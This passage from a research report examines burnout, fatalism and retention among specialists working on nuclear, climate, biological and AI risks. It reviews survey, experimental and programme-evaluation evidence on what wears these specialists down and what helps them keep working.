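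| Loss of attention | The public | Polls on the most important problems, counts of news stories and online searches |

Exhaustion and hopelessness can occur separately, but burnout questionnaires don't fully separate them. Faunalytics' *Identifying And Mitigating Burnout In Animal Advocacy* includes "I doubt the significance of my work" among typical burnout items. A well-rested researcher who has concluded that AI will kill everyone might agree with that statement, and would then score higher on burnout for a reason unrelated to workload.

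### Why activists burn out

Much of the research on burnout among campaigners comes from Cher Chen and Paul Gorski of George Mason University in Virginia. The university's *Mason professors delve into causes, symptoms of burnout among activists* (2016) describes burnout as a chronic condition in which highly committed people lose the ability to carry on their activism effectively. For one study, Chen and Gorski analysed interviews with 22 American activists from various social justice and human rights movements. The university puts the number of interviewees at 30 and reports that 77% linked illness to their burnout, which would be about 17 people out of 22 or 23 out of 30.

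Another of their studies was about activists for social justice in education. Gorski later interviewed 30 racial justice activists. At least three papers draw on those interviews, so those papers are less independent of one another than they appear in a list of publications.

Gorski sorted the causes into four kinds: activists' own emotions and dispositions, the structure of their work, attacks from opponents, and conflict within the movement. The first includes the strain of being constantly aware of other people's suffering. The second includes overwork, because small groups with little money often depend on volunteers who also have jobs.

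A culture of self-sacrifice makes overwork harder to stop. The Society Pages, summarising the education study, reports that activists felt guilty for taking time for themselves or even talking about burnout. Nah's *Navigating mental and emotional wellbeing in risky forms of human rights activism* found similar guilt among human rights activists, who admired bravery and selflessness. Some leaders also worried that admitting their own fears would demobilise the movement.

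Conflict inside a movement can be harder to bear than opposition from outside, because activists expect support from within. Activists of colour in both the education and racial justice studies described racism from white colleagues and said it contributed to their burnout. Gorski told VICE that activists also burn out when they feel an urgent need to dismantle very large systems but change is slow and new barriers keep appearing.

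Refinery29 (2022) reports that about half of the activists in one of Gorski's studies quit organising for good.

Gorski and Chen chose people who had already burned out, so their studies can't show how common burnout is. They also had no comparison group of activists who worked the same hours, had the same arguments and kept going. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what burned-out people blame, but weaker evidence of what caused their burnout. A salaried analyst at a nuclear think tank also has a different life from a volunteer organiser, though both may see a decade's work undone.

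### Surveys of people who work on the risks

In July 2026, the career advice charity 80,000 Hours broadcast an interview about a survey of people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes. Spencer Greenberg, whose team ran the survey, said each question had about 60 to 110 answers. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

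About 59% reported having experienced burnout, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of the psychological challenges. The most common complaints were difficulty switching off after work (68%) and fear of not being good enough for the job (60%). Only 29% reported hopelessness or depression, about half the share who reported burnout, and very few seemed to have a clinical disorder. But people who find the work hard were probably more likely to respond, and respondents used their own definitions of "burnout".

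Similar complaints are common in jobs unrelated to human extinction. In a 2020 survey by the journal *Nature* of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Newcomers to AI safety share some of postdocs' problems, including short-term jobs, repeated applications and colleagues who work late. So the danger itself may explain less of the strain than people who work on it assume.

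For biological risk, the closest large survey covers ordinary public health workers. In 2021 the de Beaumont Foundation and the association of American state health officials surveyed nearly 45,000 employees of state and local health departments. More than half reported at least one symptom of post-traumatic stress, and almost a third were considering leaving within a year. The survey took place during the pandemic, when some employees were also receiving threats, so it probably overstates the strain in a normal year.

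Surveys of climate scientists have mostly asked about distress and expectations. *Nature* surveyed IPCC authors in 2021, and about 60% of the 92 who replied had felt anxiety, grief or other distress over climate change. Of the 380 senior IPCC authors who answered a *Guardian* survey in 2024, 77% expected at least 2.5°C of warming. This is pessimism rather than fatalism, because a scientist who expects 2.5°C can still work to prevent 3°C.

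None of these surveys covers nuclear policy staff. N Square's interviews with nuclear professionals suggest that their field has some of the internal conflict Gorski found among activists, but the interviews don't show how many people burned out.

### How many young people think humanity is doomed?

The best-known figures on distress come from *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021). The researchers surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 each from Australia, Brazil, Finland, France, India, Nigeria, the Philippines, Portugal, the United Kingdom and the United States. A polling company recruited the respondents from online panels in May and June 2021 without telling them the subject in advance, so the sample shouldn't lean towards people who already cared about the climate.

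Overall, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives, and 55.7% said it made them think "humanity is doomed". That last share ranged from 42% in Nigeria to 74% in India.

The well-known doom figure is poor evidence of fatalism. People could answer only yes, no or prefer not to say, so a passing thought counted as much as a settled conviction. In India, 74% said that humanity was doomed and 46% said that climate change made them feel optimistic. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the Indian respondents must have said both. The figures for the Philippines imply almost the same overlap. Some people may have agreed with whatever they read, a risk that Hickman and colleagues acknowledge. Others may have answered yes to the doom question to express alarm.

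Among equally worried people, those who felt more betrayed by governments tended to have more negative thoughts about the future (a correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match). Hickman and colleagues argue that governments' failure to act is contributing to young people's distress. That's plausible, but gloomy people may also judge governments more harshly. Avaaz, which campaigns for government action on climate, paid for the survey but had no part in the analysis.

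*Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults* (Lewandowski, Clayton and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25, conducted in 2023, that was larger than the 2021 survey and used a better scale. In the newer survey, 62.9% thought humanity was doomed, compared with 46% of the Americans in 2021. This doesn't show that fatalism grew, because the newer figure counts everyone who had the thought at least "moderately" on a five-point scale.

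More important for the talent pipeline, 57.9% questioned whether the work they put into their career would matter. Yet 67.4% said they were likely to choose employers committed to sustainability, and only 8.7% planned to do nothing in response to climate change. Since 62.9% thought humanity was doomed, more than half of the sample must have believed this and still planned to act. These were only intentions, and people tend to do less than they plan.

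Newer Australian research separates worry from loss of control. Orygen's *Three in four young people say climate change is affecting their wellbeing* (May 2026) reported on 16,230 people aged 14 to 19. About 30% were worried or sad but functioned well and remained hopeful about what people could do together. Another 25% had worry and grief that interfered with daily life, and they also felt they lacked control over their lives.

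*Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* (Gordon, Bower and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 young adults from 2020 to 2021. Participants' distress was scored out of 36, based on how often they felt each of 12 emotions about climate change, with each emotion scored from 0 to 3. Higher distress was linked to rising symptoms of depression and stress, though not of anxiety. The study can't rule out other causes, such as how much alarming news people read, and the year included a pandemic and the aftermath of severe bushfires.

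### Psychic numbing and the public's attention

Someone who shows little distress may not be coping. In 1962 the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the Hiroshima bomb. Many told him they had known people were dying all around them but had very quickly stopped feeling anything. Lifton called this psychic numbing and thought it protected them at the time, though for some it lasted for years. He later argued that people who live under the threat of nuclear war also stop feeling in order to get on with their lives, and that technical language helps weapons planners do so.

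The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the same term for something less dramatic than Lifton did. Lifton thought people become numb because the horror is too great to bear. In Slovic's account, feelings respond strongly to one victim and then hardly grow as the number rises, so people never feel the horror in proportion to its size. As a purely hypothetical example, if feeling grew with the square root of the number of deaths, a disaster that killed a million people would feel only ten times as bad as one that killed 10,000.

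In an experiment published in 2007, Slovic, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein paid people $5 to fill in a questionnaire, then invited them to give some of the money to a charity that fights hunger in Africa. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. People who saw both gave only $1.43, so information about the scale of the problem seemed to weaken the girl's appeal. But Maier, Wong and Feldman later repeated the experiment online with about 1,000 people and found no such difference, so the original result is weak evidence on its own.

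Slovic and other colleagues also found that people felt less good about helping one child when they saw others whom they couldn't help. If this carries over to careers, a programme that teaches a nuclear fellow about three other catastrophic risks could make the fellow's own work feel less worthwhile. This is speculative, but mixed programmes could easily test it by surveying fellows before and after.

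Numbing may partly explain why the public loses interest, but people can also stop paying attention without becoming numb. News coverage of climate change dropped sharply when COVID-19 spread in early 2020. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed British residents in 2019 and June 2020 and found that concern about the climate had not fallen. A speaker on NEVER's podcast, quoted by Kinninmont and colleagues, said that fires in the Amazon appear on television every day, whereas nuclear weapons seem remote and a matter for governments.

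The NEVER handbook also cites a 2024 Ipsos poll in 50 countries. In it, 80% agreed that the world was heading for environmental disaster without rapid change, and 72% said they were already doing all they could. People in the second group think they have done their share and haven't given up, so a message of hope wouldn't necessarily get them to do more.

### Does fatalism stop people acting?

In his interview for the handbook, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt says that many people avoid thinking about nuclear war because they imagine it as the end of everything, and that "when people feel powerless, they push it aside". He believes they can engage once they feel they have some agency. Kinninmont and colleagues add that experts on climate communication worry about repeated warnings of a "last chance", because the audience may conclude that it's already too late.

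Kmentt's view deserves some respect because he has spent years persuading diplomats to attend conferences on nuclear war, but he mostly hears from people who came. Surveys give a more complicated picture, because frightened people often do more. *Scoping review*, a 2026 summary of research on young people's climate worry, describes a British study of 539 people aged 16 to 24. Those with more climate distress felt less in control but were more likely to take part in climate activism. Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries. Climate anxiety was associated with environmentally friendly behaviour in 24 of the countries and with activism in 12, but with worse mental wellbeing in 31.

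These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. Someone who joins a campaign will read more about the danger and may become more anxious. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, a 2025 paper, accepts that intense anxiety can paralyse people but concludes that it more often prompts them to act.

Experiments can settle the direction of cause and effect, at least for small actions. Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum (2017) gave people different texts about climate change. Those who read that individual behaviour makes no meaningful difference felt less moral duty to save energy and had weaker intentions to do so. In another experiment, people who had read such a text reported using more energy a week later. This supports Kmentt's claim, since the researchers changed only what people believed about their own influence.

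Frightening messages had mixed results in a much larger experiment. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy text about the effects of climate change increased people's willingness to share information online by about 12%, more than any other intervention. None of the interventions got participants to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several led them to do less.

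Research on health campaigns suggests how to reconcile these findings. A 2015 review of 127 papers by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages do change behaviour on average, and work better if they also tell people what they can do. Most of those messages concerned dangers that individuals can reduce for themselves, such as smoking, but nobody can do that with nuclear war.

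Worry therefore doesn't seem to stop people. The more damaging belief is that one's own effort makes no difference, which is narrower than expecting a bad outcome. A biologist may think a terrible pandemic is likely this century and still go to work, because better surveillance might save half the victims. But all of this evidence concerns ordinary people and small actions, so it is only a reasonable guess that the same beliefs drive a specialist out of a career after six years.

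### What wears people down in each field

Nuclear and climate specialists have to cope with delay and reversal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Nine days earlier the United States had left the Paris Agreement for the second time. Kmentt says of nuclear experts that "we've been going around the same arguments for decades".

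Climate and nuclear work have both made progress, but climate specialists can see theirs more easily. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the UN expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming by the end of the century. By 2025, its estimate under current policies was about 2.8°C. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than 80% since the 1980s, but most of that happened before today's newcomers were born. Some newcomers to nuclear work leave early, and the shortage of jobs after the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding the field may matter more to them than their beliefs about nuclear weapons.

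Climate specialists are more likely than those in the other fields to live with the danger they study. A researcher who studies wildfires, for example, may have to leave home because of one. Lewandowski and colleagues found that young Americans whose area had experienced more types of severe weather reported more distress.

In biological risk work, the strain follows a cycle of panic and neglect. During an outbreak, governments hire quickly and staff work far too many hours. Afterwards the money disappears, often along with the jobs. Success is also hard to see, because when prevention works, nothing happens. The strain differs from the slow frustration of arms control, and probably produces more exhaustion at some times and more disillusionment at others.

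People in AI safety more often feel that there is too little time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Luisa Rodriguez describes people who believe that everyone might die within a decade, check the news compulsively and feel unable to slow down. Some are delaying having children because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. They also worry that they could be wrong about AI and be wasting those careers. A holiday is harder to justify for someone who expects the outcome to be decided in three years than for someone who expects the problem to last 50, even though Greenberg argues that constant work makes people less effective.

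These differences affect what young specialists can usefully tell one another about staying in the work. An older arms control expert knows how to keep going after a treaty collapses, but may have little sense of what it is like to expect the decisive years to be over before age 30.

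## What helps people keep working on these risks?

Around 1980 Joanna Macy, an American activist and scholar of Buddhism, developed one of the better-known remedies for despair, a set of group workshops for people frightened by the nuclear arms race. Climate groups now use a version called the Work That Reconnects. Mongabay's obituary, *Joanna Macy, author and teacher who turned despair into connection and agency* (2025), describes her view that despair about the world is a sign of care, and that people who refuse to feel it become paralysed. Lifton's idea of psychic numbing is similar, but Macy also had a practical procedure for overcoming it.

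### From nuclear war to climate change

According to Mind & Life Podcast's *Systems Change* (2026), the method began at an academic workshop where Macy set aside her script and asked people what they really felt about the world. She wrote a pamphlet about it, which European peace activists photocopied by the thousand. Work That Reconnects' *From Despair to Empowerment*, a history written by the method's own network, credits the psychologist Chellis Glendinning and the activist Fran Peavey as co-developers. Macy published a handbook for facilitators in 1983.

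The work expanded to environmental activism in 1985, when Macy and John Seed created a ritual for Australian rainforest activists in which participants speak on behalf of other species. Later users include Extinction Rebellion and the Transition Town movement, which prepares local communities for life with less fossil fuel.

A workshop can last two hours or a whole weekend, but it always follows the same four stages:

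1. Gratitude. In pairs or a circle, people say what they are thankful for. Facilitators believe this steadies them for the next stage.
2. Pain for the world. People say aloud what frightens, saddens or angers them. In one exercise they take turns to step into a circle and pick up an object that stands for a feeling, such as a stone for fear or dry leaves for sorrow.
3. Seeing with new eyes. The facilitator presents the pain as evidence that people are connected to the rest of life, then asks them to imagine the world from another viewpoint, such as a hawk's.
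4. Going forth. Each person chooses something to do, however small, and tells the group.

Participants in the 1980s used the method to mourn a war that might never happen, but climate activists also use it to mourn places that have already burned or flooded. Chris Johnstone, who wrote *Active Hope* with Macy in 2012, told the Mind & Life Podcast that they revised the book ten years later because they no longer thought that acting in time would prevent a collapse. The new edition concentrates on what readers can do now, whatever happens.

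Phoebe Tickell, whom Macy mentored, found that workshops about grief didn't have the effect she wanted inside local councils and companies. She replaced much of the grief work with exercises in imagining other futures and taking the viewpoint of other species. Her experience matters for specialists because a foreign ministry or weapons laboratory is probably more like a council than a protest camp.

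### Does Macy's method work?

Hundreds of thousands of people have tried this approach, but the evidence for it is thin. In *Gaian psychology in practice*, Johnstone reports on residential workshops he ran in 1992 and 1993. He sent out 40 questionnaires in all, a year after each workshop, and got 31 replies. More than 90% of respondents said the workshop had strengthened their feeling that they could make a difference, and more than a quarter said it had changed their lives "very deeply".

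Six of the 31 people Johnstone asked about his own workshops reported at least slight harm. One woman rated the harm as very deep, though she rated the healing equally highly. The workshop had brought up private grief, and she left before the closing exercises and later went into therapy. The respondents had chosen to attend, and Johnstone says he did the study more out of curiosity than for academic rigour.

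More than 12,000 people have used the online course based on *Active Hope*. Over 90% of those who finished it and answered a survey said they felt significantly more motivated and more able to make a difference. But only about 400 people, or 3% of users, answered the survey, and people who disliked the course probably didn't finish it.

Other studies are smaller still. In *Exploring the effects of Joanna Macy's "The Work that Reconnects" (WTR)*, Landaeta Farizo (2023) interviewed six people who had attended a retreat in Chile. They reported understanding their emotions better and using what they had learned at work, though some found it hard to return to everyday life. In *No one talks about it*, Pigott, Nuuttila and colleagues (2024) describe workshops at Swansea University that brought scientists and engineers together with artists. The idea came partly from a glaciologist. A 12-year-old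 had asked her how she felt about the changes at the poles, which no one had asked her in decades of research. The workshop participants are the closest to risk specialists in these studies, but only ten gave written feedback, and the project had no research budget.

The best data come from a course that used one of Macy's exercises among many others. *Effects of a Novel Psychosocial Climate Resilience Course on Climate Distress* (2025) describes a ten-week course at eight University of California campuses, with meditation, discussion, expert interviews and a group climate project. About 190 students enrolled and 150 answered the first survey. By the end, students felt less climate distress and were more confident that they could cope with it and work with others on a local problem. The reduction in distress had lasted when the researchers asked again five months later.

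Students also became less likely to believe that humanity is doomed, and less likely to believe that it will do what is needed to prevent catastrophic warming. So the course seems to have reduced their fatalism without making them more optimistic. But the study had no comparison group, and students who choose such a course may be ready to feel better anyway.

A comparison group can greatly change the conclusion drawn from a study. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention* (2026) reports a small randomised trial of art and discussion groups for schoolchildren. Anxiety about the environment fell on its own, and the groups brought no additional benefit. They also did no harm, which is some reassurance for anyone who fears that talking about a danger makes people more anxious.

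### Pairing a threat with something to do

Macy's workshops make people face the danger before they choose an action. Communication researchers have tested a similar combination in short messages. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies of how people respond to images of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention but were generally poor at making people feel personally engaged. Images connected with everyday concerns did better.

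In 1992, the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed that people who see a threat first judge how serious it is, and then whether they can do anything about it. In her account, people who think they can act try to reduce the danger, while others try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

Tannenbaum's review of frightening messages gives this some support. Messages that included advice on what to do had an average effect of about 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for those without. An effect of 0.43 means the average person who saw the message responded more strongly than about two thirds of people who didn't. Messages without advice still had a positive effect, so frightening people doesn't usually backfire.

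Large climate experiments since then suggest that "fear won't do it" is too simple. Vlasceanu and colleagues tested messages in 63 countries, and a gloomy text increased sharing the most. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification*, a 2025 paper, reports some evidence that "doom and gloom" messages made people willing to put more effort into helping the climate. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025) tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Some addressed whether an action would have any effect, but those emphasising social relevance increased article sharing the most.

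*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest support for messages about effectiveness. The researchers tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured several kinds of advocacy, including whether people wrote a letter to their representative, which the researchers then delivered. The most consistently effective message described successful campaigns and said that joining in would make people happier. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) says the message "tells people that collective action has worked in the past" and can work again.

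The message combined past success with the promise of happiness, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Its main example was the Sunrise Movement, a youth campaign that helped advance the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022. Congress cut back much of that law in July 2025, so the example might encourage fewer people now.

### Believing in oneself or in the group

An efficacy belief is the belief that one's own action, or one's group's action, can make a difference. For catastrophic risks, belief in one's own action may not be enough. Suppose that 1,000 people working for a treaty raise its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. An equal share for each of them is 0.02 points, which is hard to find motivating. But someone who thinks about the whole group's effect can reasonably say that the work matters a lot.

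In a 2008 review of research on collective action, Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears found a correlation of about 0.34 between believing in a group's power and taking part, or intending to. Some of this correlation must arise because taking part in a successful protest makes people more confident in the group. Experiments by Philipp Jugert and colleagues (2016) help with this problem. Strengthening people's belief in their group's power over the environment also made them feel more capable themselves, which increased their intention to act. Belief in the group's power may therefore not compete with belief in one's own.

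Confidence in the group can also give people a reason not to act. Before a democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many of their classmates planned to go. Students who learned that more classmates planned to go than they had thought became less likely to march. A young biologist who hears that very capable people are already working on pandemic prevention might likewise look for another job. Believing that the group can succeed and still needs more people seems to help.

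### Peers and mentors

When people act together, their distress can take months to ease. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026) followed 241 people in Britain aged 16 to 35, including 151 environmental activists or volunteers. After six months, the activists and volunteers had gained about 5.6 points more than the others on a wellbeing scale of 7 to 35. They also felt more hopeful and more connected to people, but more distressed about the climate. By twelve months, their distress and its effects on daily life had fallen below the starting level, relative to the others, and they had kept some of the gain in wellbeing.

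Only 127 people answered the last survey, and they chose for themselves whether to become activists, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the pattern. If the pattern holds, a person who feels worse after three months of learning about pandemics may be going through a normal stage, but an eight-week fellowship ends too early for anyone to tell.

There are hardly any trials of support for activists. Hart's *Widening Circles of Care* is a case study of a ten-week group for women activists that combined Macy's method with drama therapy. In a thesis on student activists, Hanson found that those who treated themselves more kindly had more hope and less burnout, and that burnout was correlated with wanting to quit. These are only correlations, and burnout may make it hard to be kind to oneself.

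Trials with other workers are more useful. In 2014 Colin West and colleagues published a trial with 74 doctors at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital. Half met in small discussion groups for a paid hour every two weeks over nine months. Three months after the groups ended, the share of participants who felt seriously detached from their patients had dropped by 15.5 percentage points, while it had risen slightly among the other doctors. Part of the improvement lasted a year. The groups made no clear difference to stress, depression or job satisfaction.

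A 2008 review by Lillian Eby and colleagues found that people with mentors generally did slightly better than people without them, though this may be partly because promising people attract mentors. A programme for women starting out as economics professors avoided that problem by choosing participants at random from its applicants. The participants spent two days in small groups with senior economists, and Donna Ginther and colleagues reported in 2020 that they were more likely to remain in academic jobs years later than applicants who didn't get a place. This is probably the best evidence that a short meeting can keep people in a career. But the advice was about publishing, grants and tenure in a profession with fairly clear rules, and a mentor in AI safety can't offer equally clear guidance.

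Current fellowships mostly provide company. ERA employs a Community Health Manager, who organises weekly events to strengthen friendships among fellows and with other people in Cambridge. It also pays for lodging, travel, visas and meals during working hours, which removes some ordinary worries for ten weeks. This support is sensible and fellows like it, but ERA has published nothing on whether the events reduce burnout. The manager's role is also to support current fellows, while the hardest time may come two months after the fellowship, when a former fellow is alone and applying for jobs.

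### Working conditions

All of this help can fail to address the cause of exhaustion. If someone is exhausted because they write grant applications at night to fund their own post, a resilience course takes up another evening without solving the funding problem. Critics of workplace wellbeing programmes argue that employers offer them because they cost less than hiring staff, and because they make exhaustion seem like the worker's own fault.

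Research on doctors supports the critics to a fair degree. In 2017, Maria Panagioti and colleagues combined 19 controlled studies of efforts to reduce burnout. Efforts aimed at individual doctors, such as mindfulness and communication training, reduced it by 0.18 standard deviations, while changes to the organisation, such as lighter workloads or different shifts, reduced it by 0.45. Resilience training at work also had small benefits. Adam Vanhove and colleagues (2016) found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations soon after the training, and only 0.07 later on.

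In a 2024 paper, William Fleming of Oxford University compared 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations. Those who had used wellbeing apps, resilience courses and similar programmes were no better off than colleagues who hadn't. The data came from a single point in time, so this result may reflect unhappy people being more likely to sign up. The one apparent exception was volunteering, and these fields depend heavily on unpaid work.

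Shorter hours look more promising. In 2025 Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues reported on 2,896 employees of 141 organisations in six countries that moved to a four-day week without cutting pay. Burnout fell over six months, but did not fall in the same way at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. The employers had volunteered, so they were probably the ones that could make the change most easily. A small think tank could try a four-day week without asking a funder for more money, although a team that thinks it has three years to make AI safe may refuse.

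Job insecurity is a separate problem from overwork. A 2016 review of 57 long-term studies by Hans De Witte and colleagues found good evidence that fear of losing a job leads to worse mental health, more than the other way round. No one has tested whether longer contracts keep people in nuclear policy or biosecurity. Hospital doctors are a poor comparison for a fellow on a nine-month grant, because they have too much work but rarely worry about finding any. Even so, funders could reduce this insecurity by paying for two or three years instead of one and deciding on renewals well before the money runs out. Peer support could not have replaced the salaries lost when the MacArthur Foundation left the nuclear field.

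Workshops may still help. A well-paid researcher who lies awake thinking about extinction might benefit from Macy's exercises, but not from a better contract. An organisation that can afford only one improvement, though, should probably start with hours and contracts.

### What could people from another field add?

Kinninmont and colleagues hoped that people working on different risks would learn from one another how to lead change when they are tired. Neither the European Leadership Network nor any of the fellowships described above has published data on whether such contact reduces fatigue or fatalism, so what follows is mostly conjecture.

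The best argument for learning across fields is that another field may have had successes that one's own lacks. A climate analyst could learn from a biologist how smallpox was eradicated. The World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967, with support from both the United States and the Soviet Union despite the Cold War, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. A specialist might reply that the comparison is weak because smallpox had a vaccine and no lobby opposed its eradication. Goldwert and colleagues' results suggest that success stories can motivate people, but their examples came from climate campaigns, their audience was the general public, and they measured actions and commitments during the experiment.

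Stories of long campaigns may also affect people differently depending on how much time they think they have. Someone in arms control could be encouraged by a treaty that took 30 years, while an AI researcher who expects the outcome within five years could conclude from the same story that it's too late.

Contact with other fields may help people keep working, but it also exposes them to more bad news. Thompson and colleagues' results hint at both effects. In their statistical model, feeling more connected to other people was associated with higher wellbeing but also with more distress about the climate. One activist described going to a protest and seeing "people from all different types of causes" who gave each other hope. This comment is the closest thing to direct testimony in favour of cross-field contact, but it comes from one person in a group of six.

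Young specialists may also find it easier to speak candidly with peers in other fields. N Square's interviewees described nuclear organisations competing for the same money, and a junior analyst may not want to admit exhaustion to somebody who could be on the next hiring panel. A virologist or climate modeller of the same age is unlikely to be a rival or a future boss. If this candour is what helps, a few regular conversations with the same person would probably do more good than a monthly seminar on all four risks.

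## Have the cross-field programmes worked?

None of the cross-field programmes has published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part, so it's hard to separate what a programme caused from what would have happened anyway. The best available evidence is an outside evaluation of one nuclear funder's grants. The most common kind, and the weakest, is what fellows said about a programme soon after it ended.

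### MacArthur's last grants

ORS Impact, which had assessed the MacArthur Foundation's earlier nuclear grants, also evaluated the roughly $30 million in grants the foundation gave as it left the field. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on 62 interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. Of these interviews, 32 were with grantees and 30 were with outsiders such as nuclear experts and funders.

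ORS Impact graded four groups of grants as having made no, some, mixed or good progress, with "mixed" ranking above "some".

| Purpose of the grants | Amount | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people, organisations and ideas into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge deterrence theory | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Reduce the security risks of nuclear power as a climate solution | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
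| Keep key organisations going | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

The grants that called for the least change received the best grade. Even among their recipients, only about half had found any money to replace MacArthur's.

The 13 organisations that were supposed to bring in new people had 63 diversity policies and practices between them, 33 of which they had started during the grants. Several told the evaluators about people from their programmes who had spoken at events, published articles or found jobs in the field, but the evaluators call these success stories anecdotal. A few grantees also had the impression that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. This fits the evaluators' finding that the same people have led the field for decades and newcomers struggle to establish themselves.

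The grade may not cover NEVER. The MacArthur Foundation lists the European Leadership Network among nine organisations it funded in its last round of grants to bring in new voices. ORS Impact left out five organisations whose grants came late, and the network may be one of them.

The grants on nuclear power and climate change come closest to a test of contact between fields. The five grantees learned more about what the different groups wanted and brought some of them into the discussion. But supporters of nuclear energy and specialists in nuclear security still distrusted one another. The supporters think its benefits outweigh the risk of spreading weapons, a risk that makes the security specialists wary of new reactors. Many environmental organisations and their funders also remained opposed to nuclear power. Interviewees saw growing acceptance of it, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine,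 but a few grants are unlikely to have caused that.

More contact won't settle a disagreement like this, because the two sides want different things. Even within one BASIC project, groups of young specialists came to different conclusions about nuclear power. A programme has arguably worked if it gets each side to describe accurately what the other fears, even if nobody changes their mind.

The MacArthur Foundation paid for the evaluation, and its staff discussed the work with the evaluators, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. But the grantees knew that no more money was coming, so they had less reason than usual to flatter the funder. The foundation's short summary is more positive than the evaluation, because it lists the successes and the bad timing of the exit but leaves out the grades and the early departures.

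### What participants said

N Square's *The Innovators Network Over Time* reports that 93% of fellows who answered a survey said the network would enable them to achieve more than they could alone, 86% said it had given them new and potentially valuable connections, and 79% said they had learned new skills or encountered new topics. N Square doesn't say how many fellows answered. The percentages could come from as few as 14 of the 122 fellows it had admitted by then (with 13, 12 and 11 agreeing), which would be much weaker evidence than 100 answers.

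The wording is also a problem, because "would enable" expresses a prediction rather than a result. The same is true of another item in the survey, on which 93% expected to gain new insight into ways of reducing the nuclear threat. That figure would include any fellows who were later disappointed.

In November 2022 N Square surveyed 49 people, from beginners to senior staff, some of whom had had little contact with its work. The things they valued most included its skill at connecting people, its credibility with organisations that would otherwise ignore new ideas, and the links it made between established experts and younger people. N Square can use these answers to decide which parts of its work to keep, but a funder can't learn from them whether the work reduced any danger.

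On average, ERA's 2023 fellows scored the knowledge they had gained 8.4 out of 10, the events 7.7 and research skills 7.1. One fellow gave the events 9 for quality but 2 for organisation, a difference that an average can hide.

ERA's organisers also thought that fellows had learned more about existential risk in general than about their own subject, as one would hope from a mixed programme. They were confident that the discussion groups got fellows talking across fields, but had only "weak confidence" that mixing general and specialised events had led fellows in each field to learn from those in the others.

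Fellows may not be good judges of this either. In an experiment that Louis Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard published in 2019, physics students attended either polished lectures or classes in which they worked through problems themselves. Those in the lectures felt they had learned more but did worse on a test. A fellowship with excellent speakers could easily earn a high score for knowledge in the same way.

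Even an accurate score would not measure how much difference a programme made. A fellow who learned a lot during eight weeks in Cambridge might have learned as much from eight paid weeks with a reading list. Selection bias also tends to raise the scores, because programmes choose enthusiastic people, and those who enjoyed themselves are more likely to answer a survey. ERA's 8.4 and N Square's 93% don't show which programme was better, since the two organisations asked different questions.

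### Projects and recommendations

Finished projects are better evidence than scores because other people can inspect them. Ploughshares describes several by its Nuclear Futures fellows, including a study of how nuclear testing affected different generations in Fiji and an analysis of American strategy towards Iran. Most apply new methods to nuclear subjects, and one also tried to collect knowledge from other fields.

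The project behind *The Emerging Voices of Planetary Security* (Penrose, 2025) began with a symposium that the fellowship's hosts held in Washington in September 2024. Specialists in biosecurity and finance impressed Penrose there, and Penrose went looking for others like them, contacting more than 50 networks of early-career specialists in politics, the environment, finance, health, infrastructure, society and technology. Thirty-seven people filled in a form, listing what they thought would most shape the future of nuclear security and which of these influences affected one another. Penrose reduced about 250 answers to 47 influences with 103 links between them, and published the result as an interactive map. Eleven of the 37 then spent three hours writing scenarios for the next 50 years.

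This is good evidence that a meeting with people from other fields changed what one fellow did next, but much weaker evidence of any wider effect. Ploughshares credits the project with "ripple effects" throughout BASIC's network, but Penrose received 37 answers, fewer than one for each network contacted. Penrose doesn't report that anyone has used the map to change a policy or research, though the map had only just come out.

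Oddly, climate change has only two links to anything else on the map, although more than 15 people named it as important to nuclear security. Penrose suggests that specialists may not immediately think about how their subject connects to others. The method may be partly responsible, because Penrose removed any link that fewer than five people had mentioned. Still, the form could be an easy way to test a mixed programme. Fellows could fill it in on the first day and again six months later, so that the organisers could see whether they had started to notice more connections. A specialist could then check whether the new connections were real.

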